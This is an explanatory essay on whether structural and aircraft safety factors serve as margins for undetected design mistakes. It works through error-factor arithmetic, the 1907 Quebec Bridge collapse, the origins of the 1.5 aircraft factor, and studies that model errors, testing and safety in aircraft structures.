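# Safety factors as margins for undetected human error in engineering design

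## What a safety factor is and which mistakes it might cover

A safety factor is the ratio an engineer requires between a structure's calculated strength and the load she expects on it. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 is calculated to carry twice its heaviest expected load. The usual reason for the extra strength is that loads and materials vary. A truck may be heavier than the rules allow, or a batch of steel may be weak. A second, disputed reason is that the calculation may contain a mistake nobody has found, and a structure with extra strength may survive it.

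Builders have added extra strength since antiquity, but without a numerical factor, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson notes in his encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*. His *Safe Design* (2006) dates numerical factors to the second half of the nineteenth century. The earliest use of the term in the *Oxford English Dictionary* is from an 1858 book by W. J. M. Rankine, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. Today a single structure may have several factors, because each guards against one way of failing, such as permanent deformation or fatigue. Some fields add a fixed margin instead of multiplying, as air traffic control does with the minimum distance between aircraft.

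### A rope, a crate and a slip

Load is what a structure must carry, and resistance is what it can carry before it fails. Suppose an engineer needs a rope to lift a crate she thinks weighs 1,000 pounds. She uses a safety factor of 2, so the rope needs a calculated resistance of 2,000 pounds. The supplier doesn't have that rope and sends the next size up, which has a listed strength of 2,200 pounds. The supplier also rates its ropes cautiously, and this one would actually hold 2,500 pounds.

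The realised safety factor is the ratio of true resistance to true load, regardless of the calculated value. If the crate really weighs 1,000 pounds, the realised factor is 2.5, which is 1.25 times the stated factor of 2. The difference is hidden reserve, strength that the stated factor does not count.

Hidden reserve comes from rounding up, from alternative paths by which a structure can carry its load, and above all from cautious methods of calculation. *Structural design code of the 21th century*, from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), uses the term "hidden safety" for the strength that results when code writers keep their models simple and cautious. This reserve can be large. Galambos (1981), in *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, gives the example of a two-span steel beam that engineers could size in two ways under the American steel specification of 1978. An elastic calculation,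 which limits the stress at the most stressed point, led to a beam with a mean resistance 2.6 times its mean load. A plastic calculation, which allows for the beam shifting load to its less stressed parts before it collapses, led to a lighter beam with a ratio of about 1.8. For the same loads, the elastic method gave the beam over 40 percent more strength.

Some members have no such reserve. In a 1980 report for the US National Bureau of Standards, *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, Ellingwood, Galambos and colleagues collected statistics on typical members. On average, steel beams had 7 percent more resistance than the nominal value, and high-strength bolts in tension had 20 percent more. Concrete beams without stirrups, the steel loops that strengthen a beam against shear, had 7 percent less.

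Now suppose that the figure on the crate was in kilograms. The crate weighs about 2,200 pounds, 2.2 times what the engineer believed. That number is the error factor: the number by which an undetected mistake divides the realised safety factor. In general,

realised safety factor = intended safety factor × hidden reserve ÷ error factor.

For the rope this comes to 2 × 1.25 ÷ 2.2, or about 1.1, so the rope barely holds. A rope with a true strength of exactly 2,000 pounds would have a realised factor of 0.9, and the crate would fall. If the rope holds, the engineer may never learn that she made a mistake.

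The error factor need not equal the size of the mistake. Ellingwood and colleagues describe a structure on which the wind pulls one edge upward while the structure's own weight presses that edge down. The weight produces 400 pounds per square inch of compression and the expected wind produces 500 of tension, which leaves a net tension of 100. The material can take 200, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But a wind load only 20 percent higher produces 600 of tension, which doubles the net tension to 200, the material's limit. An engineer who underestimates the wind by that much has made a mistake with an error factor of 2. The National Bureau of Standards report cites work that attributes the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this effect.

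Some mistakes make a structure stronger. If an engineer counts the same load twice, for example, the error factor is below 1. A safety factor cannot cover some other mistakes, such as leaving a hook unfastened, because a thicker rope would not prevent the failure.

### What the factor is for

Hansson, who cites papers by F. Knoll (1976) and F. Moses (1997), gives five sources of failure for which, on standard accounts of structural mechanics, safety factors compensate:

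1. loads higher than the designer foresaw;
2. material worse than the designer foresaw;
3. an imperfect theory of the way the structure fails;
4. failure mechanisms that may be unknown;
5. human error, which his encyclopedia entry narrows to error "in design or calculations".

Other lists of what safety factors cover do not mention mistakes. Galambos writes that safety factors account for natural variation in the loads, for the material properties, for the accuracy of the theory and for the precision of the analysis, and he ends the list with "etc."

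The five items mix variability, model error and gross error. Variability is the scatter in loads, materials and dimensions that remains even if nobody makes a mistake. Model error is the difference between reality and the result of an accepted calculation method, correctly used. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, expresses it as actual strength divided by predicted strength, and engineers know it fairly well for common members. In the tests that Galambos tabulates, sturdy steel beams averaged 1.02 to 1.06 times the predicted strength, with a scatter of 6 or 7 percent; plate girders in shear averaged 1.03 times, with a scatter of 11 percent. Gross error, which Galambos's tables do not include, is a mistake in design, construction or use that departs from accepted practice, such as a wrong load, a missed failure mode or a misread drawing.

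Whether a mistake counts as a model error or a gross error depends on what engineers know at the time. Overlooking a failure mechanism is a model error if no engineer has yet seen it, but a gross error once textbooks describe it. *Human Errors and Bridge Management Systems* (2001) describes human error as hard to define formally.

*Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* (1987), a review article, attributes most structural failures, and most of their costs, to errors in planning, design, construction and use rather than to scatter in loads and strengths. *Influence of human error on structural reliability* reaches the same conclusion. Safety factors could still be preventing many failures from mistakes. If they had prevented nearly every failure from scatter and half of those from mistakes, most of the remaining failures would still come from mistakes.

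Thorburn and MacArthur, writing when the European codes and their partial factors (separate factors for each kind of load and material) were new, argue that too much attention to the factors hides the real danger to the public, which is gross error. In their view, adjusting the factors affects economy and serviceability instead.

### From a ratio to a probability

The main alternative to the safety factor is the probability of failure. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that resistance and load both vary, so their quotient has a distribution of values, and no single value has engineering significance. It concludes that the probability of failure should replace the safety factor.

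To calculate that probability, start from the fact that a structure fails when the ratio of resistance to load drops below 1, which is to say when the logarithm of the ratio drops below 0. Assume that resistance and load are independent and that each follows a lognormal distribution, one that turns into a bell curve when one takes logarithms. Then the logarithm of their ratio follows a bell curve too. Its centre lies near the logarithm of mean resistance over mean load. Its width depends on VR and VS, the relative scatters of resistance and load (each is a standard deviation divided by a mean). The reliability index is the number of standard deviations between the centre of this curve and the point of failure:

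reliability index = ln(mean resistance ÷ mean load) ÷ √(VR² + VS²).

The approximation is good as long as both scatters stay below about 0.30. A higher index means a safer design.

If a member's mean resistance is 2.5 times its mean load, VR is 0.12 and VS is 0.20, the index is the logarithm of 2.5 (0.916) divided by the square root of 0.0144 + 0.0400 (0.233), or about 3.9. The failure probability is the share of a bell curve's area more than 3.9 standard deviations below its centre, which is about 4 in 100,000. If "load" means the highest load in fifty years, as it does in the National Bureau of Standards report, this is the chance of failure over fifty years.

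The scatters in the example are ordinary. Ellingwood and colleagues use 0.11 for a common type of reinforced concrete beam in bending, 0.13 for a steel beam, 0.10 for dead load (the weight of the building), and 0.25 for live load (the people and goods in it). A VS of 0.20 suits a member that carries mostly live load. Galambos puts typical indices between 2 and 6 and estimates very roughly that each additional unit makes failure ten times less likely.

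The formula also illustrates the critics' objection to a single ratio, since the same ratio can go with very different chances of failure. With the ratio still at 2.5 and VR at 0.12, a member carrying only dead load, with a scatter of 0.10, has an index of about 5.9 and a failure probability of roughly 2 in a billion. If the member carries only live load, with a scatter of 0.25, the index is 3.3 and the probability is about 1 in 2,000, which is roughly 200,000 times higher. For guarding against variability, this kind of calculation is a better guide to how much strength a structure needs, and it remains in use. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains Europe's structural codes by the relation between partial factors and probabilities.

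The probabilities are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Ellingwood and colleagues computed the index of one steel beam with the formula above and got 5.25. With a formula that uses the difference between resistance and load instead of their ratio, they got 3.97. Converted to probabilities of failure, the two results differ by a factor of nearly 500. The uncertainty comes from the tails of the distributions, where failures happen and data are scarce. Hansson points out that test results on materials are often too few to tell one plausible distribution from another, and the choice of distribution makes far more difference at the extremes than near the middle. Ellingwood and colleagues therefore call such a probability "notional" and advise engineers to use it for comparing designs.

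The figure of 4 in 100,000 is also notional because it assumes no gross errors. The statistics behind VR and VS describe loads and members as they are when nobody has made such an error. A mistake that lowers the ratio of 2.5 also reduces the index.

### Dangers without a probability

Ellingwood and colleagues account for imperfections less serious than mistakes by widening the scatter of a load or a resistance. This allows for idealised models, uncertainties in calculation and departures from the standard cases, and where they lack data they rely on professional judgment. The wider scatter represents many small inaccuracies reasonably well, but it is a poor way to represent a mistake such as a misread drawing, which doesn't occur in most buildings but takes away half the strength in a few.

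Hansson's more basic objection is that it is difficult to see how a calculation could correct itself for the possibility that it is wrong. If an engineer enters a probability that the calculation contains a mistake, that probability becomes another input to a calculation that may be mistaken. Decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as in roulette, and of uncertainty when they are not. Hansson puts imperfect theory, unknown mechanisms and human error under uncertainty, because all three concern errors in the theory or in its use.

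Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, and leaving them out would then lead to disaster.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers should use both probabilistic assessment and safety factors. They argue that probabilistic assessment helps engineers set priorities and judge the effect of safety measures, but that in most applications uncertainty prevents it from giving an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

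This is a good reason to keep some margin, but it doesn't determine how much. If no one can say how likely or how large mistakes are, the argument gives no reason to prefer a factor of 2 to a factor of 3. The comparison with a ship also makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is. Lifeboats work however the hull failed, but a safety factor multiplies a load that the engineer may have got wrong, so it protects only against mistakes up to a certain size. We therefore need to find out how large real mistakes are.

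### The argument step by step

The case for sizing safety factors with undetected mistakes in mind runs as follows.

1. Engineers make gross errors, and checking misses some of them.
2. An error that stays in the design divides the realised safety factor by its error factor.
3. The structure survives if the intended factor times the hidden reserve exceeds the error factor, with enough left over for the ordinary scatter of loads and materials.
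4. A good share of real errors have error factors small enough for this.
5. Nobody can give such errors a trustworthy probability beforehand, so the notional failure probability leaves them out.
6. For the protection it gives against these errors, extra strength costs less than the alternatives, chiefly better checking.
7. Whoever sets a safety factor should therefore make it larger than variability and model error alone require.

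The division is simple arithmetic and few engineers would deny that their colleagues make mistakes, so the argument is most open to challenge on how large the errors are and how much it would cost to catch them another way. A modest margin covers most serious mistakes if their error factor is typically 1.3. But if it is typically 4, raising a code's safety factor from 2 to 2.5 makes every building more expensive and saves hardly any of them.

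The phrase "safety factors cover human error" can also mean three things that need different evidence. It can mean that the people who chose the factors intended them to cover mistakes. Testing this requires historical evidence of their reasons, because a list of purposes like Hansson's gives only the standard accounts, not why a committee chose a particular number. It can mean that factors have in fact absorbed some mistakes, whatever anyone intended, as happened with the rope and the kilograms. Testing this requires comparing the size of a known mistake with the margin in a real structure. Or it can mean that engineers ought to size factors for mistakes. Even many cases in which a factor prevented a failure would not establish this, because the same money might have paid for a second engineer to check the calculations.

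Evidence about structures that stand despite design mistakes is hard to find. Most structures do not collapse, so, as Thoft-Christensen observes, their real reserves of strength are generally unknown. Investigators go through the calculations line by line after a collapse, but usually nobody looks for mistakes in a structure that is still standing.

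## The Quebec Bridge, 1907: high permitted stresses and an underestimated weight

On August 29, 1907, the Quebec Bridge collapsed into the St Lawrence River during construction. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*, a later engineering study, reports 75 deaths and 11 survivors among the workers on the span. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, had decided years earlier to let the bridge's steel carry more stress than was customary. The designers then underestimated the bridge's weight, which used up part of the remaining margin. The Canadian government appointed a Royal Commission of three engineers to investigate, and its *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) records the loads and stresses in enough detail to compare the margin with the mistakes.

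The design was a cantilever bridge. From a pier near each shore, a 562.5-foot cantilever arm was to reach out over the river, balanced by a 500-foot anchor arm running back towards the land. A 675-foot suspended span would hang between the two cantilever arms. The upper chords of the arms (the long members along the top) were in tension, and the lower chords were in compression.

### A longer span and higher stresses

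The first plans put the main piers 1,600 feet apart. In May 1900 Cooper recommended 1,800 feet, so the piers could stand in shallower water. He expected this to save at least a year of pier work, keep the piers away from the heavy ice of the main channel, and make the project easier to finance. He estimated the extra cost at $200,000, provided the specification also changed. The company, which had only about $50,000 in stock subscriptions in June 1899, agreed.

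Cooper's amendments of 1903 raised the train loads, lowered the wind loads and raised the permitted stresses. A permitted stress is the largest force per square inch of steel that a designer may plan for. The safety factor is the member's strength divided by the permitted stress, so raising the permitted stress lowers the factor. Cooper allowed about 21,000 pounds per square inch under ordinary loads. He allowed 24,000 for trains 50 percent heavier combined with a third of the maximum wind, an extreme case that he thought would never occur.

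Engineers customarily permitted much lower stresses. C. C. Schneider, an engineer the government hired to review the design, wrote in a report printed with the Royal Commission's *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908) that ordinary bridges used about half the elastic limit, the stress beyond which steel stays deformed. Cooper apparently assumed an elastic limit of 32,000, so this custom would have permitted about 16,000. The Forth Bridge in Scotland, the only bridge with a comparable span, carried at most 17,000 in compression, and its steel was about 25 percent stronger. The designs of two other bridges in the Commission's comparison allowed 21,000 for dead load but only half as much for live load. That rule would have allowed roughly 17,000 overall for the Quebec chord that failed first.

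The Royal Commission believed that the stresses Cooper permitted under ordinary loads had no precedent in bridge engineering, but it accepted his reason for permitting them. In a span this long, about two-thirds of the stress in the main members came from the bridge's own weight. Higher permitted stresses allow thinner, lighter members, which reduces the load they have to carry.

The commissioners even wrote that a stress of 24,000 would not be unsafe if the designers had estimated the loads correctly, the stresses acted as assumed, the elastic limit of the finished members reached 32,000, and the details suited such a stress. These conditions amount to assuming that nobody has made a serious mistake. At Quebec the estimated loads were wrong, the details were too weak, and the Commission thought that the elastic limit of the plates might be little above 27,000.

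In July 1903, R. C. Douglas, the government's bridge engineer, criticised the high stresses, and his department proposed hiring an independent engineer to examine the drawings. Cooper objected that this "puts me in the position of a subordinate, which I cannot accept." The government gave way, and the Royal Commission found that everyone treated Cooper's approval as final from then on. He was approaching seventy and in poor health, lacked adequate staff, and never visited the site while the steelwork was going up.

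### The weight estimate

A designer has to estimate a bridge's weight before designing its members, because they must carry their own weight. She can then calculate the weight from the drawings, correct the estimate, and repeat until the estimated and calculated weights agree. For ordinary spans, the first estimate is usually good enough.

P. L. Szlapka, who designed the bridge for the contractor, the Phoenix Bridge Company, estimated in April 1904 that it would weigh at most 62.7 million pounds, or 31.4 million for each half. The dead loads in his calculations add up to about the same figure. When the contractor recalculated the dead loads in June 1907, each half contained about 35.3 million pounds of steel, 13 percent more. Dead load accounted for two-thirds of the stress, so the extra weight should have raised the total stress by about 9 percent. The Royal Commission put the increase at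 nearly 10 percent.

Later authors connect the error with the longer span. ENR's *Construction History* says that nobody recalculated the stresses after Cooper lengthened the span, and *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* faults Cooper for not requiring a new calculation of the dead load after the change. The Royal Commission's documents suggest a slightly different mistake. The contractor's tender for the 1,600-foot span assumed about 23,000 gross tons, or 51 million pounds, so Szlapka's 1904 figure was already about a fifth higher. But nobody checked the new figure against the finished drawings. The drawings for the anchor arm were nearly complete early in 1905, before erection began, and would have given its weight to within one or two percent. The Commission blamed the pressure of work in the design office and Szlapka's confidence in his own numbers. Cooper had asked Szlapka whether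 his men had estimated the weights carefully, and accepted his answer without checking.

Cooper learned of the error from an inspector's report of February 1906. By then the workshops had finished the anchor arm and part of the cantilever arm, and six panels of the anchor arm were in place. He estimated that stresses would be 7 to 10 percent higher than planned, an error factor of about 1.1. He judged this safe and let the work continue, so for the last eighteen months before the collapse he was relying on the margin to cover a known error. The Commission thought the error serious enough to condemn the bridge even if the lower chords had been sound.

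### Four ribs and their latticing

The Royal Commission found that the collapse began in the lower chords of the anchor arm near the main pier, and that their defective design caused it. According to *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*, chord A9L buckled first, and chord A9R followed immediately.

Each of these chords consisted of four ribs, each made of wide plates riveted together. Light diagonal bars, called latticing, connected the ribs. No real column is perfectly straight or perfectly loaded, so it bends a little under compression, and the bending tends to make the ribs slide past one another. The latticing resists this sliding, which makes the four ribs act as one thick column. If the latticing fails, each rib acts as a separate thin column and buckles at a much lower load.

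Euler's formula, which gives the stress at which a long elastic column buckles, indicates how much depended on the latticing:

buckling stress = π² × E ÷ (l ÷ r)².

E is the stiffness of steel, about 29 million pounds per square inch, and l is the column's length. The radius of gyration, r, measures how far the steel lies from the column's centre line. Chord A9L was 684 inches long with a radius of gyration of 16.2 inches, which gives a buckling stress of about 160,000 pounds per square inch. That is more than twice the breaking strength of the steel, so a chord acting as a single piece should have reached the steel's limit before it buckled. But the 16.2-inch radius applies only if the ribs act together. With a radius one-tenth as large, the buckling stress would be about 1,600 pounds per square inch.

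The latticing was no stronger on large chords than on small ones. Chord A9L, with a cross-section of 781 square inches, had the same latticing as A1L, at the other end of the anchor arm, with 301. For its size, the Quebec chord had less lattice area and less rivet area than the chords of the earlier bridges the Royal Commission examined. The specification also allowed rivet shear stresses of up to 18,000 pounds per square inch under extreme loads, although tests showed that riveted joints start to give at 12,000 to 15,000.

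The investigators disagreed about how much engineers of the time could have known. The commissioners found no generally accepted formula for latticing, and did not believe that the profession understood large steel columns. Schneider disagreed, and maintained that an engineer could calculate the forces in lattice bars accurately enough. The weakness of the chord was largely a model error if the Commission was right, and a gross error if Schneider was. The Commission's main criticism, that the designers had a testing machine and did not use it to check their theories, falls somewhere in between.

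### How much the margin could absorb

The Royal Commission concluded from tests on other large columns that it was not safe to expect the Quebec chords to withstand more than 32,000 pounds per square inch. The table compares this strength with the stresses Schneider lists for A9L.

| Case | Stress in A9L (pounds per square inch) | 32,000 ÷ stress |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loads, as permitted | 21,200 | 1.51 |
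| Ordinary loads, finished bridge at its true weight | 24,000 | 1.33 |
| Extreme loads, as permitted | 24,000 | 1.33 |
| Extreme loads, finished bridge at its true weight | 29,700 | 1.08 |
| Unfinished bridge on the day of the collapse | 16,800 | 1.90 |

On paper, the margin was large enough to cover the weight error. The intended factor under ordinary loads was 1.5, and dividing it by 1.1 to account for the error leaves nearly 1.4. According to Schneider's figures, the margin was slightly smaller, but the chord was still just strong enough even in the extreme case.

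In fact A9L failed at 16,800, with no trains on the bridge and with less stress than Cooper permitted for everyday use. The chord had only about half the strength that the column tests suggested, an error factor of about 1.9. For the finished bridge under ordinary loads, the realised safety factor would have been

1.5 ÷ 1.1 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.7.

If Szlapka had got the weight right, the safety factor would still have been only about 0.8. The bridge would have fallen anyway, though probably later, which agrees with the Commission's finding that the weight error "tended to hasten the disaster."

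The figure of 1.9 is rough because the stress of 16,800 is an average over the whole cross-section. Schneider noted that the joints between lengths of chord could not bear evenly under every load, so parts of A9L must have carried more than the average.

Customary stresses would probably have prevented the collapse on August 29 but would not have made the bridge safe. With a permitted stress of 16,000, the intended factor is 2. The chord would have been about a third larger, and the stress that day would have been about 12,700, well below the 16,800 at which A9L failed. For the finished bridge, however, the factor would have been 2 ÷ 1.1 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.96. The bridge might have stood for years under light traffic and then failed when heavy trains filled both tracks. This estimate is optimistic, because it ignores the weight of the extra steel and assumes that the designers would have strengthened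 the latticing in proportion, which they had not done between A1L and A9L.

The Royal Commission wanted a larger margin and recommended that compression members in major public structures be stressed to no more than half their ultimate strength, a limit of 16,000 pounds per square inch for the Quebec chords. It also observed that engineers had for some time loaded steel as heavily in compression as in tension with complete success, although columns are weaker. It attributed this success to their rarely going much above half the elastic limit. If that is correct, the customary margin had protected engineers from a gap in their knowledge of columns without their noticing. Cooper's higher stresses removed this protection, much as modern optimisation can remove reserves that designers do not know they depend on. The evidence is indirect, however, because the Commission did not measure how close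 any of the older bridges had come to failing.

The Royal Commission attributed the collapse to errors of judgment by Szlapka and Cooper, and explicitly ruled out neglect, a wish to economise and a lack of common professional knowledge as causes. Most of the blame nevertheless fell on Cooper, according to *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*. The commissioners thought that engineers could already build an unquestionably safe bridge of this span, but only with considerably more metal than they would need if they understood columns better.

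Using more metal to guard against these two mistakes would have been expensive. Schneider estimated that the lower chords needed at least 50 percent more steel to bring their stresses within safe limits. Adding up the weights from the finished drawings would have exposed the underestimated weight with some clerical work, and testing a scaled-down chord would probably have exposed the other mistake.

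## The 1.5 factor for aircraft: whether it covers wrong analysis

Airliners have a safety factor of 1.5, about the same as the Quebec Bridge's calculated factor under ordinary loads. The limit load is the highest load the designers expect the aircraft to meet in service, and the aircraft must carry it without harmful permanent deformation. The aircraft must also carry the ultimate load, which is 1.5 times the limit load, without breaking. Engineers at NASA deny that this margin is meant to cover mistakes in the analysis, but researchers in Florida have calculated how much protection it gives against them.

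### From 2.0 to 1.5

*The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, traces the history of the 1.5 factor to the early 1920s, when designers of military aircraft checked three situations: the start of recovery from a dive, the final pull-up, and inverted flight. The safety factor was then nominally 2.0, and engineers often understood it as the ultimate load divided by the highest probable load. They could not yet predict aerodynamic loads on the wings and tail accurately.

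The US Air Corps introduced the factor of 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a general requirement in March 1934. Until then, each type of aircraft had its own load factors. A single number let the Air Corps hold every type to the same standard. The federal rule for transport aircraft still requires a factor of 1.5 on the limit loads unless another rule specifies otherwise.

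The factor of 1.5 came from experience, not theory. According to Zipay and colleagues, engineers observed that aircraft whose designs implied a factor of about 1.5 were flying safely, and they settled on that number as they gathered flight data. The Air Corps had already adopted the factor for tail loads when it began using the aluminium alloy 24ST, whose breaking strength is about 1.5 times the stress at which it deforms permanently. This is evidence against the explanation, which some engineers believe, that the factor came from that ratio in aluminium. In other aircraft materials of the period, the ratio ranged from 1.25 for spruce in compression to 1.85 for one kind of aluminium sheet.

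It is hard to say what a factor chosen in this way covers. The aircraft that flew safely met gusts, contained some weak parts, and presumably had some mistakes in their calculations. A factor of 1.5 was enough for all of these together, whatever its advocates had in mind. But we can't tell from the safe record how many mistakes there were or how large they were.

### What NASA engineers say the factor covers

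Zipay and colleagues write that the factor is intended to cover loads above the limit load in service, and the bending and twisting that such loads cause, which can endanger the structure. It is also intended to cover parts that are thinner than the stress analysis assumed but still within the manufacturing tolerance. Analysts cannot treat each of a spacecraft's tens of thousands of parts individually, so for many parts of the Space Shuttle they could use the average thickness on the drawing or 1.10 times the minimum thickness, whichever was less. A part made at the minimum thickness could therefore be up to 9 percent thinner than the one in the calculation.

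Aircraft rarely meet loads above the limit, but it does happen. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes after an engine failure. The people aboard felt forces of up to 5 g, and the aircraft survived. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up in turbulence over Japan, where the gust load was far above the design limit. A factor of 1.5 protects against some of these events, and a lower factor would protect against fewer.

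Zipay and colleagues also say the factor does not cover errors in the structural analysis, poor design practice, statistical variation in material properties, or manufacturing mistakes such as misdrilled holes or missing components. They call it "merely a serendipitous occurrence" if the extra strength saves an aircraft with a manufacturing mistake. This contradicts two of the five purposes on Hansson's list, compensating for weak material and for human error.

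They exclude material variation because designers already account for it by using cautious strength values for each material. They exclude manufacturing mistakes because quality assurance is responsible for catching them. Both exclusions are meant to avoid double counting, and both are persuasive as rules for designers.

Their argument about analysis is weaker. They point out that the factor is older than digital computers and finite-element programs (which divide a structure into small pieces to calculate its stresses), and conclude that no part of it can be there to correct errors made with these tools. This shows only that the engineers of 1934 weren't thinking of finite elements. They may still have been thinking of mistakes, which an engineer can also make with a slide rule.

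A better reason for the exclusion is that a mistake uses up margin that the aircraft may need for something else. If an error factor of 1.2 has reduced the realised safety factor from 1.5 to 1.25, the aircraft will break at a gust load that a correctly designed one would survive. An engineer who knows about the error and decides that the margin covers it is accepting less protection against gusts. Cooper made this kind of decision at Quebec when he learned that the bridge was heavier than planned.

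### A factor of 2.0 instead of a test

Spacecraft usually have a factor of 1.4. It originated in a study at the US Air Force's Wright Air Development Center, connected with the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned crewed spaceplane. To save weight on the booster, the engineers combined a factor of 1.4 against breaking with a factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. They intended the 1.4 only for that booster, and only together with the 1.1. NASA programmes later accepted 1.4 with a factor of 1.0 against permanent deformation. To make up for the smaller margin, engineers developed other safeguards, such as updating the software on launch day to control the loads during ascent.

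Testing every load-carrying part of a spacecraft is often impractical, and some programmes gave untested parts a higher factor instead. The untested launch shroud of the Skylab space station had a factor of 3.0. Untested metal parts of the Hubble Space Telescope had a factor of 2.0, and the rules for the International Space Station allowed 2.0 for untested structures designed mainly for loads in orbit. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center recommends 2.6. According to Zipay and colleagues, the 2.0 factor spread from one programme to the next until many designers treated it as a general rule that a part with this factor needed no test.

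These designers were using margin to guard against wrong analysis, since the purpose of a strength test is largely to check the analysis. Raising the factor from 1.4 to 2.0 makes a part 1.43 times as strong, so an untested part with an error factor of 1.43 is as strong as a correctly analysed part with the ordinary factor. If the error factor is 2 or more, the untested part fails at or below its limit load, unless it has hidden reserve.

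Zipay and colleagues call the practice unacceptable. They argue that a high factor cannot overcome poor design, ineffective quality control, a wrong understanding of how loads travel through the structure, incorrect analysis, or a material that breaks without warning. They cite the requirements of Constellation, NASA's programme for returning to the Moon, which state that no "analysis-only" factor removes the need for testing. Under the same requirements, engineers decide case by case whether to certify a structure by analysis and which factor to use. An engineer may therefore accept extra metal in place of a test for a particular part, but there is no standard amount of metal that replaces a test.

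### Errors that a whole fleet shares

Acar, Kale and colleagues (2006) estimate in *Structural Safety Measures for Airplanes* that a factor of 1.5 alone corresponds to a failure probability of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Structural failures of real transport aircraft are far rarer, at about 1 in 100 million per flight segment, so something else must account for most of airliners' safety.

The researchers distinguish errors from variability, and define an error as something that is the same for every aircraft of a type. If the designers of the Boeing 737-400 overestimate the strength of a wing panel, every 737-400 has the same weak panel. Variability differs from one aircraft to the next, as when one aircraft contains a weaker batch of aluminium or flies through a worse storm. The researchers count both model errors and mistakes as errors, as long as these stay within set limits.

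In *Effects of Structural Tests on Aircraft Safety*, Acar, Haftka and Kim describe a version of the model in which a small region of the structure fails if the stress in it exceeds its strength. They allow errors of up to 10 percent in the calculated load, 10 percent in predicting when a structural element fails, and 10 percent in predicting when the whole structure fails. The region's thickness can be wrong by up to 3 percent and its width by up to 1 percent. Every error within these limits is equally likely. In addition to these errors, the load on individual aircraft has a scatter of 10 percent and the strength of the material has a scatter of 8 percent. The researchers set the error limits by judgment because data on real errors are very rare.

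The formula for the reliability index shows roughly how much these errors matter. With a ratio of 1.5 and only the scatter in load and strength, the combined scatter is 0.128 and the index is 3.2, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 8 in 10,000. If we treat the errors as additional scatter, the combined scatter rises to 0.164 and the index falls to 2.5. The failure probability is then about 7 in 1,000, which is almost nine times as high and within the range that Acar and colleagues give for the factor alone. This probability is an average over many aircraft types, and a single type can be much safer or much more dangerous depending on the errors its designers happened to make.

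Cautious material values add a good deal of protection. Designers commonly use a "B-basis" strength, which at least 90 percent of the material exceeds, with 95 percent confidence. With a scatter of 8 percent and 50 test samples, this value is about 13 percent below the average strength. A part designed with it has about 15 percent more metal than one designed for the average, which raises the ratio of 1.5 to about 1.73. In the same rough calculation, the failure probability falls from 7 in 1,000 to about 4 in 10,000. Designers add the extra metal because materials vary, but in an aircraft with good material it also protects against errors.

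The last of the three measures that Acar and colleagues model is the certification test, in which the manufacturer loads a complete structure to the ultimate load. They find that the safety factor, the cautious material values and the certification test together might reduce the failure probability to about 1 in 10 million. They suggest that cautious assumptions about loads explain the remaining difference from the accident record. In *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, a conference abstract on the same work, Acar, Kale and Haftka also mention redundancy, which means that other parts of the structure can take over the load if one fails.

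Testing a single aircraft can reveal an error because the whole fleet shares it. The test reveals much less about variability, since the next aircraft may contain weaker metal. To account for this, federal rules in *14 C.F.R. Subpart C* require manufacturers to correct strength test results for the material of the test structure, unless the load can move to other elements when one fails.

Acar and colleagues find that certification tests help most when safety factors are low and when errors, rather than variability, cause most of the uncertainty. Errors matter here because a single test can reveal a flaw in the design but not how much individual aircraft vary. Tests help less when the factor is high, probably because most of the flawed designs would have survived in service anyway, so rejecting them prevents few failures.

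Redundancy, by contrast, works better when errors are small, according to *Comparing Effectiveness of Measures That Improve Aircraft Structural Safety* (Acar, Kale and Haftka, 2007). This is presumably because the same wrong calculation can weaken both the part that fails and the part that should take over.

The detailed model also lets us compare the effect of testing with the effect of adding weight. Acar and colleagues assume that a manufacturer normally tests three copies of a structural element. Without these tests, the failure probability at the same weight is 48 percent higher, and the manufacturer would need 1.67 percent more weight to bring it back down. Leaving out the certification test raises the failure probability by only 10 percent at the same weight, probably because the element tests have already removed many of the errors.

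The absolute probabilities in these studies are less reliable than the comparisons. In the study of element tests, the failure probability is about 6 in 100,000, hundreds of times higher than the 2006 estimate. Acar and colleagues regard their figure as very pessimistic because they assume that every aircraft experiences its limit load.

The errors in the model are also fairly small. If they all take their worst values at once, the part has only 71 percent of the load-carrying area it should have, an error factor of 1.4. No single error in the model could therefore use up the whole factor of 1.5, so the model shows how the factor covers ordinary inaccuracy but leaves out errors as bad as the one in the latticing at Quebec.

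### A mistake larger than the designers expect

Matsumura, Haftka and Kim, in *Contribution of Building-Block Test to Discover Unexpected Failure Modes*, simulate a larger mistake in 1,000 designs of the same part with a safety factor of 1.4. The designers believe that their stress calculations are accurate to within 10 percent, but in 100 of the designs the calculated stress is 25 percent too low. They chose this proportion after engineers at Boeing and Airbus estimated that about one structural element in a hundred has such an unexpected problem. Since an aircraft has many elements, they assume that one aircraft design in ten contains an element with this problem.

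The designers then test each design at the ultimate load, first on three copies of the part and then on an assembled structure that contains it. The failure probabilities in the table are for the lifetime of an aircraft.

| Group of designs | Number of designs | Mean failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Without the large mistake | 900 | 1.5 in 10 million |
| With the large mistake | 100 | 5.8 in 100,000 |
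| All designs before testing | 1,000 | 6.0 in 1 million |
| Designs that passed both tests | 609 | 0.7 in 10 million |

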